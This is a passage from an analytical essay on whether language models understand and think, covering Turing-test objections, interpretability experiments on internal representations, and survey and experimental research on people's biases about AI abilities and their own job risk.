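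People also give bad explanations for their judgments. In the 1970s, psychologists asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right and said it was better made. They had still made a judgment, so a bad explanation doesn't show that no judgment took place.

A test that doesn't rely on explanations comes closer to Turing's oral examination. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define a concept and then to use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but it chose a word that didn't rhyme when asked to fill a gap in a poem with that scheme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. A student who can define a rhyme scheme has usually understood it, so examiners rarely need to check further. They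 did need to with these models, which could define a concept correctly and still fail to use it.

This is better evidence against understanding than the octopus thought experiment, because the models actually failed, and in a way that people rarely do. But it covers only particular concepts and the models of 2025, and a later model that used every concept correctly would not provide the same evidence. It also doesn't support the argument of Searle's followers, who think the model would understand nothing even if it rhymed perfectly.

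### A board inside the network

Critics often say that a language model only predicts the next word. That describes the task engineers first train it on, but not how the network does it. In principle, the network could use something like Block's table, or it could keep track of what the words are about. Researchers have tried to find out which by examining the numbers a network computes as it works.

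In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from millions of games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The network never saw a board, and nobody told it that there was one. It learned to suggest legal moves almost without error. The researchers then did two things:

1. They trained a second, simple program, called a probe, to guess from the network's internal numbers what was on each square. It was nearly always right, so information about the board was in there somewhere.
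2. They altered the internal numbers so that the probe would report a different disc on some square. The network then suggested moves that were legal on the altered board.

The second step matters more because a probe may find information that a network contains but never uses. When changing the "board" changes the network's moves to match, the network must be using that information.

The Othello network is a small example of what the functionalist hoped to find in the law firm's program. Something in it plays part of the role of a belief that a certain square is black, since it changes as the game goes on and affects what the network does next. But that is a very thin sort of belief, because the network doesn't want to win and Othello is a tiny world with exact rules.

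Results for full language models are more varied. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave models the names of places and found that a simple probe could read each place's approximate latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. The models had evidently learned a rough map from text. This result alone doesn't show that a model uses the map when someone asks for directions.

Anthropic's researchers found evidence of the second kind when they studied how a Claude model writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the next line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending, and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So a program that produces one word at a time can still prepare a sentence around a later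 word. Block's table would not need to do this, because somebody else would already have written the whole line.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identified a small set of patterns inside Claude, each associated with a word that the model was ready to use but might never write. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report what these patterns represent, change them when asked to think about something, and use them to solve a problem silently. The patterns developed in training without anyone designing them. Psychologists call information that people can use for reasoning and speech in this way "consciously accessible". Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether such access in a machine comes with any experience.

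### How far the inner evidence goes

Some inner maps are inaccurate. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It nearly always gave a valid route, but the map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. When they closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid routes fell from almost all to about two-thirds, whereas a driver who knew the city would have found a way round.

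The same network could therefore seem to understand the streets or not, depending on whether anyone tested it with a detour. This is also a reason not to generalise from the Othello board to contracts. Researchers would have to find the model's representation of a contract, alter it and see whether the model's advice changed as it should. They have done this for very few complex subjects.

Researchers may never be able to explain everything a language model does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but that this has proven difficult and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety sooner. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.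 Neither change is evidence that models don't understand anything. Neuroscientists can't fully explain a lawyer's brain either, and nobody concludes from this that she doesn't understand contracts. But anyone who says a model is nothing but pattern matching, or that it reasons just as people do, is claiming to know more about how it works than the people who study it.

Anyone who thinks understanding means having inner states with the right functions now has some reason to say that language models understand some things, though unevenly. Searle's followers can accept all these experiments without changing their view, because the man in the Chinese room could record an Othello board in symbols he doesn't understand, and let someone alter the record, without learning that it was a board. But Searle's followers can no longer reasonably suppose that the only alternative to human understanding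 is a big book of stored replies.

### "That's not thinking"

The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls in its title for a new benchmark. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a post about Jones and Bergen's result, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, includes the comment that people shouldn't yet say AI has passed. The Turing Test had been the most famous test of machine thinking for 75 years, but it lost much of its authority at about the time machines began to pass it, so an enthusiast may well suspect that the doubters would have dropped any test a machine could pass.

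*Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, describes how each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made the point more briefly in about 1970, when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. He was joking, but someone who really defined intelligence this way could never lose the argument, and would no longer be making a claim about machines, since no discovery about them could count against it.

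Turing offered an explanation for the habit before it had a name. In the last section of his 1948 report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that we feel little temptation to call a thing intelligent if we can explain and predict its behaviour. In the 1952 broadcast he said that once people can see cause and effect in the brain, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work". He added that one might then be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand.

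This fits chess programs well, because their programmers could say exactly how the programs chose a move, but it fits language models badly. Nobody can fully explain how language models produce their answers, so by this standard they should seem more intelligent than any earlier machine, and to many people they do. To others, the phrase "it only predicts the next word" may feel like an explanation and so make the models seem less intelligent, although it leaves out nearly everything researchers want to know.

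It can be right to change the standard for what counts as thinking. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue was playing the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised it didn't. He had a good reason to drop chess as a test of thought, since Deep Blue could play superb chess and do nothing else. In people, skill at chess goes with other mental abilities, and he had wrongly assumed that it would in machines too.

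A language model that passes for a person is harder to dismiss as a program that can do only one task, because the same kind of system can also translate, write programs and prove theorems. Anyone who says that conversation turned out not to require understanding needs some other reason.

### Who said it beforehand

Revising the test is less likely to be an evasion if someone had pointed out the flaw before machines passed. The main objections came decades earlier: Jefferson's dates from 1949, Searle's from 1980, and Block's, including his complaint about gullible judges, from 1981. Searle and Block even assumed that the machine would pass. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the game tests for specifically human intelligence, which is close to what Jones and Bergen concluded after watching people play it.

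Many AI researchers had also lost interest in the test by then. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford's 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful* argued that imitating people was a poor goal for the field. It was published thirty years before language models passed the test, so its criticism could hardly have been an excuse for that result.

The objections pass this check, but some of the people now using them may not. Suppose a columnist wrote in 2015 that machines obviously don't think because none has ever passed the Turing Test, and writes today that passing is no evidence of thinking, citing Searle. This doesn't affect Searle's argument, but the columnist's two positions are inconsistent. If a machine's failure made it less likely that machines think, a machine's success must make it at least somewhat more likely. Enthusiasts are inconsistent too if they dismissed the test as a party trick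 while machines were failing it and now cite it as proof.

An objection raised after the result can still be honest. People sometimes discover a test's flaws only by running it, as when ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o. The objection is more credible if it would have applied whatever the result, and ELIZA's score would have counted against the test just as much if GPT-4.5 had failed.

People who think the existing tests were too easy can also say in advance what test would be hard enough. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing Test by 2029. Under their written terms, three judges would each spend two hours questioning the machine and two hours questioning each of three people. This test is much more demanding than Jones and Bergen's games, and Kapor agreed to it when no machine was close to passing.

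## Whether people think less of AI when it threatens human uniqueness

When someone abandons a test soon after machines pass it, a critic may suspect that hurt pride is the reason. This is hard to check for one person. Psychologists can look for such an effect in people generally by making AI seem more threatening to one randomly chosen group than to another, then comparing what the groups think of it.

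The critic claims that people who feel threatened by AI underrate what it can do. Most experiments on the subject measure how much people like AI, value it or are willing to use it, and few measure how capable they believe it is. Someone can dislike AI or refuse to use it and still believe that it performs well.

### How much mind people see in machines

In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot. Respondents saw two characters at a time and judged, for example, which could feel more pain. Their answers varied mainly along two dimensions. *Experience* covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and *agency* covers those such as self-control, memory and planning. People credited the baby with a lot of experience and little agency, and God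 with the reverse. They rated the robot below adult humans on both dimensions, but *Edible agents with perceptible minds* notes that the gap was especially large for experience.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that other studies have found one dimension or three. Still, someone who thinks a machine feels nothing may readily agree that it can plan and remember, abilities that matter more for most thinking work than feeling does.

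Many people also credit chatbots with some experience. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of 300 US adults gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious, and that frequent users rated its chances higher. The two-thirds figure includes everyone who answered above the bottom of the scale, even those who thought it very unlikely. According to Pauketat and colleagues, many laypeople believe that sentient AI already exists or will exist before 2030, although experts agree that it does not exist yet. Designers can encourage such beliefs. In experiments that Chen and colleagues (2025) review, people often credited AI systems with more human qualities if the systems were polite or looked human.

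People are sometimes plainly wrong to see a mind in a machine, as when they confided in ELIZA. Since people also make the opposite mistake, a critic can't assume that whoever sees less mind in a machine is the biased one.

In four experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it autonomous led people to see more of a mind in it and to find AI in general more threatening. This seems to count against the simple idea that feeling threatened makes people deny that machines have minds, but the description itself told people that the AI could govern itself, which may have raised their ratings of its mind enough to hide a smaller defensive reaction.

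### What people say makes them human

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that when the program AlphaGo beat the best players of the board game Go, people tended to talk about what AI still couldn't do. The two psychologists suspected that people were changing their idea of what it means to be human, and tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants.

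They began with 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of these to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In another experiment, merely telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

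Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade logic and the other shared attributes, but people didn't. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the two researchers add that they collected their data before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

These experiments measured which human traits people value. After reading that AI was improving, a person could decide that love is essential to being human and still expect AI to write better briefs than she does. People could also respond this way without feeling threatened. Someone asked what is special about bats might mention wings after thinking about mice, but fur after thinking about birds. An article about AI might likewise lead readers to compare people with computers, which seem to differ from people most in humour and love.

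Santoro and Monin did ask about ability in a preliminary survey of 200 people. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, including doing computations and remembering things. If they meant this literally, they badly underrated computers. But by "remembering things" they may have meant remembering a wedding rather than a million phone numbers. The survey also hadn't threatened their sense of human uniqueness before they gave their ratings.

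Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find that people considered agency less important to being human when a robot seemed to have more of it. In the second experiment, the fall was 0.42 points. The more capable robot also raised people's sense that machines threatened human distinctiveness by 1.01 points, and each point of threat was associated with a fall of 0.08 in the importance of agency. Multiplying these figures gives 0.08, so by their estimate threat accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. Xu and colleagues also measured people's idea of humanity rather than their view of what the robot could do.

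People sometimes react to a humanlike machine by thinking less of people. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which participants who saw an emotional, dancing robot then rated humans as more mechanical or animal-like. When the researchers said the robot had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, participants instead saw people as more human.

### If AI's gain is our loss

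Wang (2026), in *Defending Human Identity*, comes closer to the critic's charge, summarising ten studies of the belief that AI is a zero-sum rival, so whatever it gains, humans lose. This belief made AI seem more of a threat to human identity, and people responded with what Wang calls "competence denial" and by refusing to identify with AI. The effect was stronger when AI was superior and when people and AI shared the task. It was weaker for dangerous tasks, which makes sense if pride is involved, since few people mind a machine being better at dangerous work.

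If "competence denial" means a lower estimate of what AI can do, this is the kind of evidence the critics need. But Wang's conference abstract gives no sample sizes, effect sizes or question wording, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was or whether people's estimates were too low.

Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis have much more data in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, from 39,004 people in six studies. Most respondents thought that when technology gains autonomy, people lose it, and this belief made them less willing to adopt new technology. But they may not have thought less of the technology, because anyone who expects a machine to take away her control has a reason to avoid it even if it works perfectly.

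People can feel threatened by AI and still be willing to interact with it. For a dissertation at the University of Würzburg, Grundke had 104 people work with a robot and 589 others work online with a simulated AI. Both machines did job-relevant tasks better than humans. Participants felt that the machine threatened their status, but those who felt this more strongly were more willing to interact with it, contrary to Grundke's expectation. Perhaps they felt threatened because they could see how good it was. If so, threatened people could rate AI highly in surveys even if feeling threatened lowers their opinion of it somewhat. Only an experiment that assigns the threat at random can separate the two effects.

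### The same story under two labels

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) asked people to rate short pieces of creative writing, telling some readers that AI had written a piece and others that a person had. Across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. In an earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), the same researchers found no meaningful effect for short stories but a negative one for emotionally evocative first-person poems.

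The researchers tried to remove the effect by changing the narrator, replacing human characters with aliens or robots, asking readers to judge coherence instead of artistry, and giving some readers an article about AI's impressive abilities. None of these changes reliably reduced it. One experiment suggested that giving the AI a name and a face strengthened the effect, but two further experiments didn't confirm this.

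The AI-written pieces may simply have been poor, so Raj and colleagues used five prize-winning stories in their last experiment. The stories came from competitions held between 2018 and 2022, so people had presumably written them without AI. Among 1,572 readers, labelling the stories as AI-written lowered their appeal by 0.39 points, and labelling them as written by a person with AI lowered it by the same amount.

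These readers were clearly biased against AI, but not necessarily because the label hurt their pride. People may enjoy a war memoir less after learning that its author never went to war, even if they think it is just as well written. In two of the experiments, with about 900 people each, Raj and colleagues asked readers whether AI threatened their identity. Feelings of threat did not explain the lower ratings, but a sense that the writing was inauthentic did. People may not recognise a threat to their pride, but the result is still evidence against the critic's explanation.

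Most of these ratings concern appeal or enjoyment, but in some of the experiments the label also lowered ratings of quality. Because the words were identical, the lower quality ratings are closer to a mistake about performance, though rating one poem poorly is not the same as estimating what AI can do.

### Judging an argument

In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, participants read judgments of people's behaviour without learning who had written them. Across three studies, they found it less plausible that AI had written the judgments about morality than those about competence, although the result was inconsistent. The studies measured beliefs about AI's ability but did not vary how threatening AI seemed, so participants could have been defending morality as uniquely human, or they might just have read a lot of clumsy moral advice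 from chatbots.

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, also withheld the labels when they asked 129 students in China to rate the reasoning in two short texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a student. About nine in ten guessed correctly which was the AI's. On a five-point scale, students who had just attended a lecture on argument gave the AI's text 3.46 and the student's 3.78. Those who had not attended gave 3.56 and 4.20.

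Students mostly listed the strengths of the text they preferred and the weaknesses of the other. Those who preferred the AI's text overlooked its invented evidence, and those who preferred the student's overlooked its digressions. Cun and colleagues then gave another 233 students the texts and a questionnaire about AI writing. Students' opinions about AI's logic best predicted how they rated the two texts, which the researchers take to show that preconceptions bias judgment.

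That is possible, but the students may have formed their opinion of AI's logic partly from the text they had just read. The study used only one pair of texts, and the AI's text contained fabricated evidence. One table, as printed, shows that students who preferred the AI's text had a lower opinion of AI's logic. This is the reverse of the stated conclusion, presumably because someone mislabelled the columns. The study measured beliefs about performance, but it can't show that threat affected them.

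### Unease at work

Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 296 students in Poland for *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*. They created the AGAWA scale, a set of four statements about generative AI at work. Students who scored high thought, for example, that AI would support their work and that using it raised no moral objection.

The researchers compared these scores with three possible sources of resistance. A favourable attitude to AI had a correlation of −0.56 with unease about interacting with AI, −0.44 with unease about AI that has human characteristics, and only −0.23 with belief in human uniqueness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Attitudes shared about 31% of their variation with unease about interacting and 5% with belief in uniqueness.

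Sikorski and colleagues nevertheless interpret the link between believing humans are unique and disliking work with AI as "a motivated effort" to protect that uniqueness. A survey taken at one time can't show this, because someone who thinks humans are unique might dislike working with AI for other reasons, such as not enjoying its company.

The scale mainly measures approval and willingness. The original questionnaire also included a statement very close to denial as this report defines it, that AI would not surpass human intellectual abilities in the respondent's lifetime. The researchers dropped it because the answers didn't fit well with those to the four statements they kept. So students' expectations of AI's abilities were evidently separate from their readiness to work with it.

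### Welcome and unwelcome forecasts

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a University of Utah dissertation, Meikle (2018) asked people what they believed about machines' abilities while varying how unpleasant the prospect was. In the first of three such experiments, participants chose how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied. For example, if humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improved by 50% a year, computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

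The table shows how much people agreed with the forecasts in all three experiments, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment each participant rated four forecasts, so the table gives the average for all four, with one of them as an example.

| Participants | More welcome forecast | Agreement | Less welcome forecast | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 802 | Computers far surpass chimpanzees | 4.54 | Computers far surpass humans | 4.29 |
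| 639 | Four forecasts with good consequences, such as that machines can do most human tasks by 2060, which frees people to pursue their passions | 4.15 | Four forecasts with bad consequences, such as that machines can do most human tasks by 2060, which causes mass unemployment | 3.66 |
| 909 | Machines help people do nearly all jobs, which brings prosperity | 4.09 | Machines replace people in nearly all jobs, which brings poverty | 3.48 |

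People agreed less with the unwelcome forecast in every pair, as the theory of motivated reasoning predicts. But the forecasts in each pair also differed in how plausible they were. It is easier to believe that a computer will outdo a chimpanzee than a human, and a machine can help with a job long before it can replace the person who does it.

The second experiment is a better comparison because, in the 2060 example, the claim about ability is the same in both versions. Meikle also gave some participants four forecasts with no consequences attached, good or bad. Their average agreement was 4.16, almost the same as for the pleasant forecasts, so adding consequences lowered agreement only if they were bad. But a participant could have believed that machines would do most tasks by 2060 and still disagreed with the bad version because she expected new jobs to appear. To find out whether fear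 of unemployment changed her view of the machines, Meikle would have had to ask about their abilities separately.

### Explanations that need no motive

People might also underrate AI because they have seen a machine make a mistake. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues published in 2015, people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and chose whether to rely on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They were more forgiving of human mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

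A formula for predicting students' grades does little to threaten people's sense that humans are unique. People may assume that a formula will repeat a mistake that a person would learn from, which was a sensible assumption about most software.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies in *AI aversion or appreciation* and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for attention to them as individuals. MIT Sloan cites forecasting stock trends as a task for which people readily choose AI over human experts. A general need to feel superior to machines would not explain this preference, since forecasting takes a lot of intelligence.

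Another possible cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how much a quantity will grow when it increases by the same percentage each year. Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, what a $1 deposit would be worth after 20 years. At 10% a year, the answer is $6.73, and 61% guessed too low. At 50% a year, it is $3,325, and 98% guessed too low, with a typical guess of about $40. If AI's abilities grow exponentially, this bias could lead even someone with no feelings about AI to expect far too little of it.

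It is less clear that this bias explains many people's views of AI. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but skill at writing briefs need not grow at the same rate. Meikle expected the bias to make ordinary people forecast slower progress than experts, but the median participant forecast slightly faster progress, with an even chance by 2040 of a machine that could carry out most human professions. Experts in an earlier survey had said 2045, though they may have had the same bias.

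Some people don't know what machines can already do. In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people when machines would be able to do various tasks, including four that machines had already done. Median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of people said never. One of the four was beating a professional poker player, and a program had beaten four professionals in a tournament that January.

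People could also be generalising from old tools, as Turing thought. In *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, Xiong, Hou and colleagues found less bias against AI art among students with more exposure to AI, as one would expect if unfamiliarity caused the bias. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it, and Raj and colleagues found no consistent link between familiarity and how much the AI label lowered ratings.

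*A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* describes a theory by Levin, Adams, Saylor and Biswas that people at first distinguish sharply between human and nonhuman agency. They begin to treat the two as alike only after further thought, for instance when a robot does something they didn't expect. On this theory, a hasty denial that machines can think could come from a habit of classification rather than a wish to defend human uniqueness.

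### An experiment that could separate them

To isolate the effect of threat, researchers would have to vary it while giving everyone the same evidence, and pay people for accurate answers. They could do it as follows:

1. They give a model and a group of law students the same 110 legal questions, mark the answers and keep the results secret.
2. They show every participant the model's and the students' marked answers to ten of the questions, mistakes included.
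3. A random half of the participants read that such questions test the kind of judgment that makes humans unique. The other half read that the questions are routine.
4. Each participant estimates how many of the remaining 100 questions either the model or the students got right, again chosen at random.
5. Each participant earns $10, minus ten cents for every question by which the estimate is wrong.

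The estimates for the students are needed because the passage about judgment may just make the questions sound harder. Suppose the passage lowers the average estimate from 60 to 50 for the model and from 58 to 56 for the students. Harder-sounding questions could explain about two points of each drop, which leaves eight points of the model's drop to attribute to the threat. If professional pride is responsible, the effect should also be larger in lawyers than in plumbers.

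The other explanations predict different results. If people are reacting to the machine's mistakes, replacing an ordinary mistake with a ridiculous one should lower their estimates for the model, whichever passage they read. If they are generalising from old tools, they should start with low estimates and raise them after seeing the ten answers, again whichever passage they read. Exponential growth bias should appear only if the researchers also ask how a later model will do, because the current model already exists.

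Payment helps to separate what people believe from what they like to say. When political scientists paid Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics, Democrats and Republicans disagreed much less. If paying participants for accuracy made the effect of threat disappear, the unpaid participants were probably expressing their dislike of AI. If the effect persisted, the threat had probably changed what they believed.

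The experiment would need about 1,300 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in Meikle's chimpanzee experiment.

Since the researchers know the model's real score, they could also check whether threat makes people less accurate. If the model got 50 questions right, the participants who read that the questions were routine, and guessed 60, would have guessed too high. Those who felt threatened would be right on average, even though pride had lowered their estimates.

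## Whether people underrate the risk to their own jobs

Fear of losing one's job is easier to study than wounded pride, because pollsters have asked workers about it for years. Their results seem to support Turing's suspicion that people who fear for their jobs deny what machines can do, because most people expect machines to take jobs but far fewer expect to lose their own.

### Other people's jobs

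In the summer of 2015, Pew Research Center interviewed 2,001 American adults by telephone. Smith (2016), in *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*, reports that 65% thought robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work then done by humans within 50 years. Yet 80% of the 1,100 who had jobs thought their own job would still exist in its current form, and 18% thought it would not. Just 11% worried that their employer might replace them with machines or software, while 26% worried about losing their jobs because their company was badly run.

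Newer surveys have found similar gaps. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,397 US adults, including 800 with jobs. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* describes a survey of over 1,500 American workers. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* describes a poll of over 4,500 adults in four countries by YouGov and Udemy, which sells training courses. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle*, analyses the answers that 5,145 workers gave Pew in December 2022.

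| Source | Belief about others | Share | Belief about oneself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Machines will do much of the work humans do | 65% | My job won't exist in its current form | 18% |
| Ford | AI will have a major impact on workers generally | 71% | AI will have a major impact on me | 40% |
| EIG | AI threatens the availability or quality of jobs | 42% | AI threatens my career | 24% |
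| Digital Watch (UK only) | I am concerned about AI's impact on the economy | 70% | I am worried about its effect on me | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 70% | I am concerned that AI may make my job obsolete | 30% |

Most of these pairs of questions aren't quite parallel. Machines could do much of the work humans do without eliminating many jobs, and a major impact could be a good one. EIG's questions match best. Its respondents were hardly more hopeful for themselves than for others: 31% saw AI as an opportunity for their own career, and 28% saw it as one for jobs in general. The answers differed mainly in how many people expected AI to make no difference: 38% for their own career and 24% for jobs in general.

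Both kinds of worry have grown. In Quinnipiac's polls, worry about jobs in general rose from 56% to 70% in a year, and workers' worry about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*, 71% expected AI to mean fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

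Fewer workers expect to lose their jobs than worry about it. In a Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2026), 18% of respondents said it was "very" or "somewhat" likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, such as a fire.

### What a gap can prove

Suppose a country has 100 workers. Of these, 80 call their own jobs safe and 20 don't, and 30 will lose their jobs. Even if all 20 pessimists are right, the other 10 people who lose their jobs must have called them safe, so at least 10 workers are wrong.

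We can't tell from the survey which ten are wrong. Nor can we tell whether any particular worker had bad reasons for her answer, since a careful forecast can turn out wrong. At worst, all 30 lost jobs belong to people who called theirs safe, which still leaves 50 of those 80 people right. If only 15 jobs are lost, all 80 could be right.

The gap between the two percentages in each row of the table proves even less. Suppose 100 workers all correctly expect AI to take 30 of their jobs, and each knows whether their own is among them. A pollster would find that 100% expect AI to cut jobs and only 30% expect to lose their own. That 70-point gap is wider than any in the table, though no worker is mistaken. It arises because the general question is about whether AI will take any jobs, while the personal one is about a particular job.

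A better survey would ask all workers to estimate both their own chance of losing their job and the average worker's chance. If their estimates averaged 15% for themselves and 30% for the average worker, they couldn't all be right, because the average worker's risk is the average of all the workers' individual risks. Counting the people who think they are safer than average wouldn't be enough, because most workers can be. If ten workers face a 90% risk and the other ninety face 5%, the average is 13.5%, and ninety people are right to say they are below it.

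### Optimism and inside knowledge

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students how likely various events were to happen to them compared with their classmates. On average they thought good things were more likely to happen to them and bad things less likely. Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism, and psychologists have since found it for many kinds of misfortune. This bias would lead workers to underrate the risk to their jobs even if they had no particular feelings about machines.

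Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a similar pattern in a representative sample of Poles. Respondents thought AI posed the least risk to themselves and those close to them, more to someone in their city, still more to a fellow citizen, and the most to "a person in the world". Age, education and professional status made little difference to this pattern.

But people also know more about their own work than about anyone else's. Suppose the senior partner at the law firm thinks AI will replace accountants but not lawyers. She knows that she spends much of her day calming clients and guessing what a judge will tolerate, which nobody would learn from reading her briefs. All she sees of her accountant's work is a tax return. The accountant, who spends his day getting missing receipts from clients like her, may think the opposite. Both may be overrating the risk to the other's job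 rather than underrating the risk to their own.

Inside knowledge could explain part of the Polish pattern, since people know more about their friends' work than about strangers' work. It explains less well why a stranger's job seems safer in the same country than elsewhere, because few people know much about either job.

Some people also have good reason to feel safe because they are close to retirement. In Ford's analysis, workers aged 65 or over were about 20 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves, even when they had the same view of the impact on workers generally. The question covered a 20-year period, and most of the older workers will have retired before it ends.

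### Who is afraid

Critics usually accuse educated people of denial. If fear for their income makes people deny the danger, those whose work AI does best should be the most likely to say they are safe. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 32% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. The two groups had almost the same view of AI's effect on jobs in general. Among workers with a college degree, 30% were concerned about their own jobs, the same share as among those without one.

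Smith reports that 17% of manual workers but only 5% of others were concerned in 2015 that machines or programs would replace them. The two surveys asked different questions, and Quinnipiac's ten-point difference is only slightly more than chance might produce in groups of about 300. Still, worry seems to have shifted towards office workers as machines became better at office work, which is what one would expect if people were noticing what machines can do.

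Workers' fears for their own jobs also vary with income. Only 21% of workers in Quinnipiac's richest households, those with over $200,000 a year, feared for their jobs, although 62% of them used AI at work. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025), a survey of 5,273 workers, likewise found that those on low and middle incomes were more likely to expect fewer opportunities for themselves. Richer workers may worry less because they have savings or own the firm, though a critic could say that they are deceiving themselves.

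People who use AI often have seen what it can do and where it fails. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, by Makridis, draws on four waves of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026. Workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Fear was also greater in occupations where generative AI can do more of the tasks.

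To test three explanations of the gap, Ford compared heavy and light AI users among workers who expected a major impact on workers generally. If a danger feels more real once people have met it, heavy users should be more likely than light users to expect a major impact on themselves. If people reason towards comfort, heavy users should be less likely to expect one, because they can seize on the failures they have seen. If optimism is a fixed habit, use should make no difference. Ford found that 59% of heavy users and 49% of light users expected a major impact on themselves.

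This counts against motivated reasoning as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. Ford acknowledges that heavy users may have jobs that AI really will change more. They might also have worried even more if they hadn't been comforting themselves, since the survey measured only how worried they ended up. Also, 35% of these workers counted as heavy users within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so most of those users were presumably thinking of other software.

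EIG found the opposite. People who didn't use AI were 18 points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their own career, and 31 points more likely to see it as a threat to jobs. EIG suggests that using AI may reassure people by showing them its limits, but some people may also avoid AI because they already see it as a threat. EIG compared users with non-users, while Gallup compared frequent users with occasional ones. Both findings could be true if non-users and daily users worry most and occasional users worry least.

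This makes it harder to argue that fear causes denial, because someone who dreads being replaced by a machine must think the machine might be able to replace her. Defenders of the claim can answer that people don't notice the fear, and that those who have talked themselves out of it tell pollsters they aren't worried. But then both worried and unworried workers fit the theory, so no survey of worry could count against it. A more useful test would be to give people unwelcome news about their jobs and see whether they accept it.

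### Telling workers about their own occupation

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, did this with 3,012 workers in Germany in May and June 2022:

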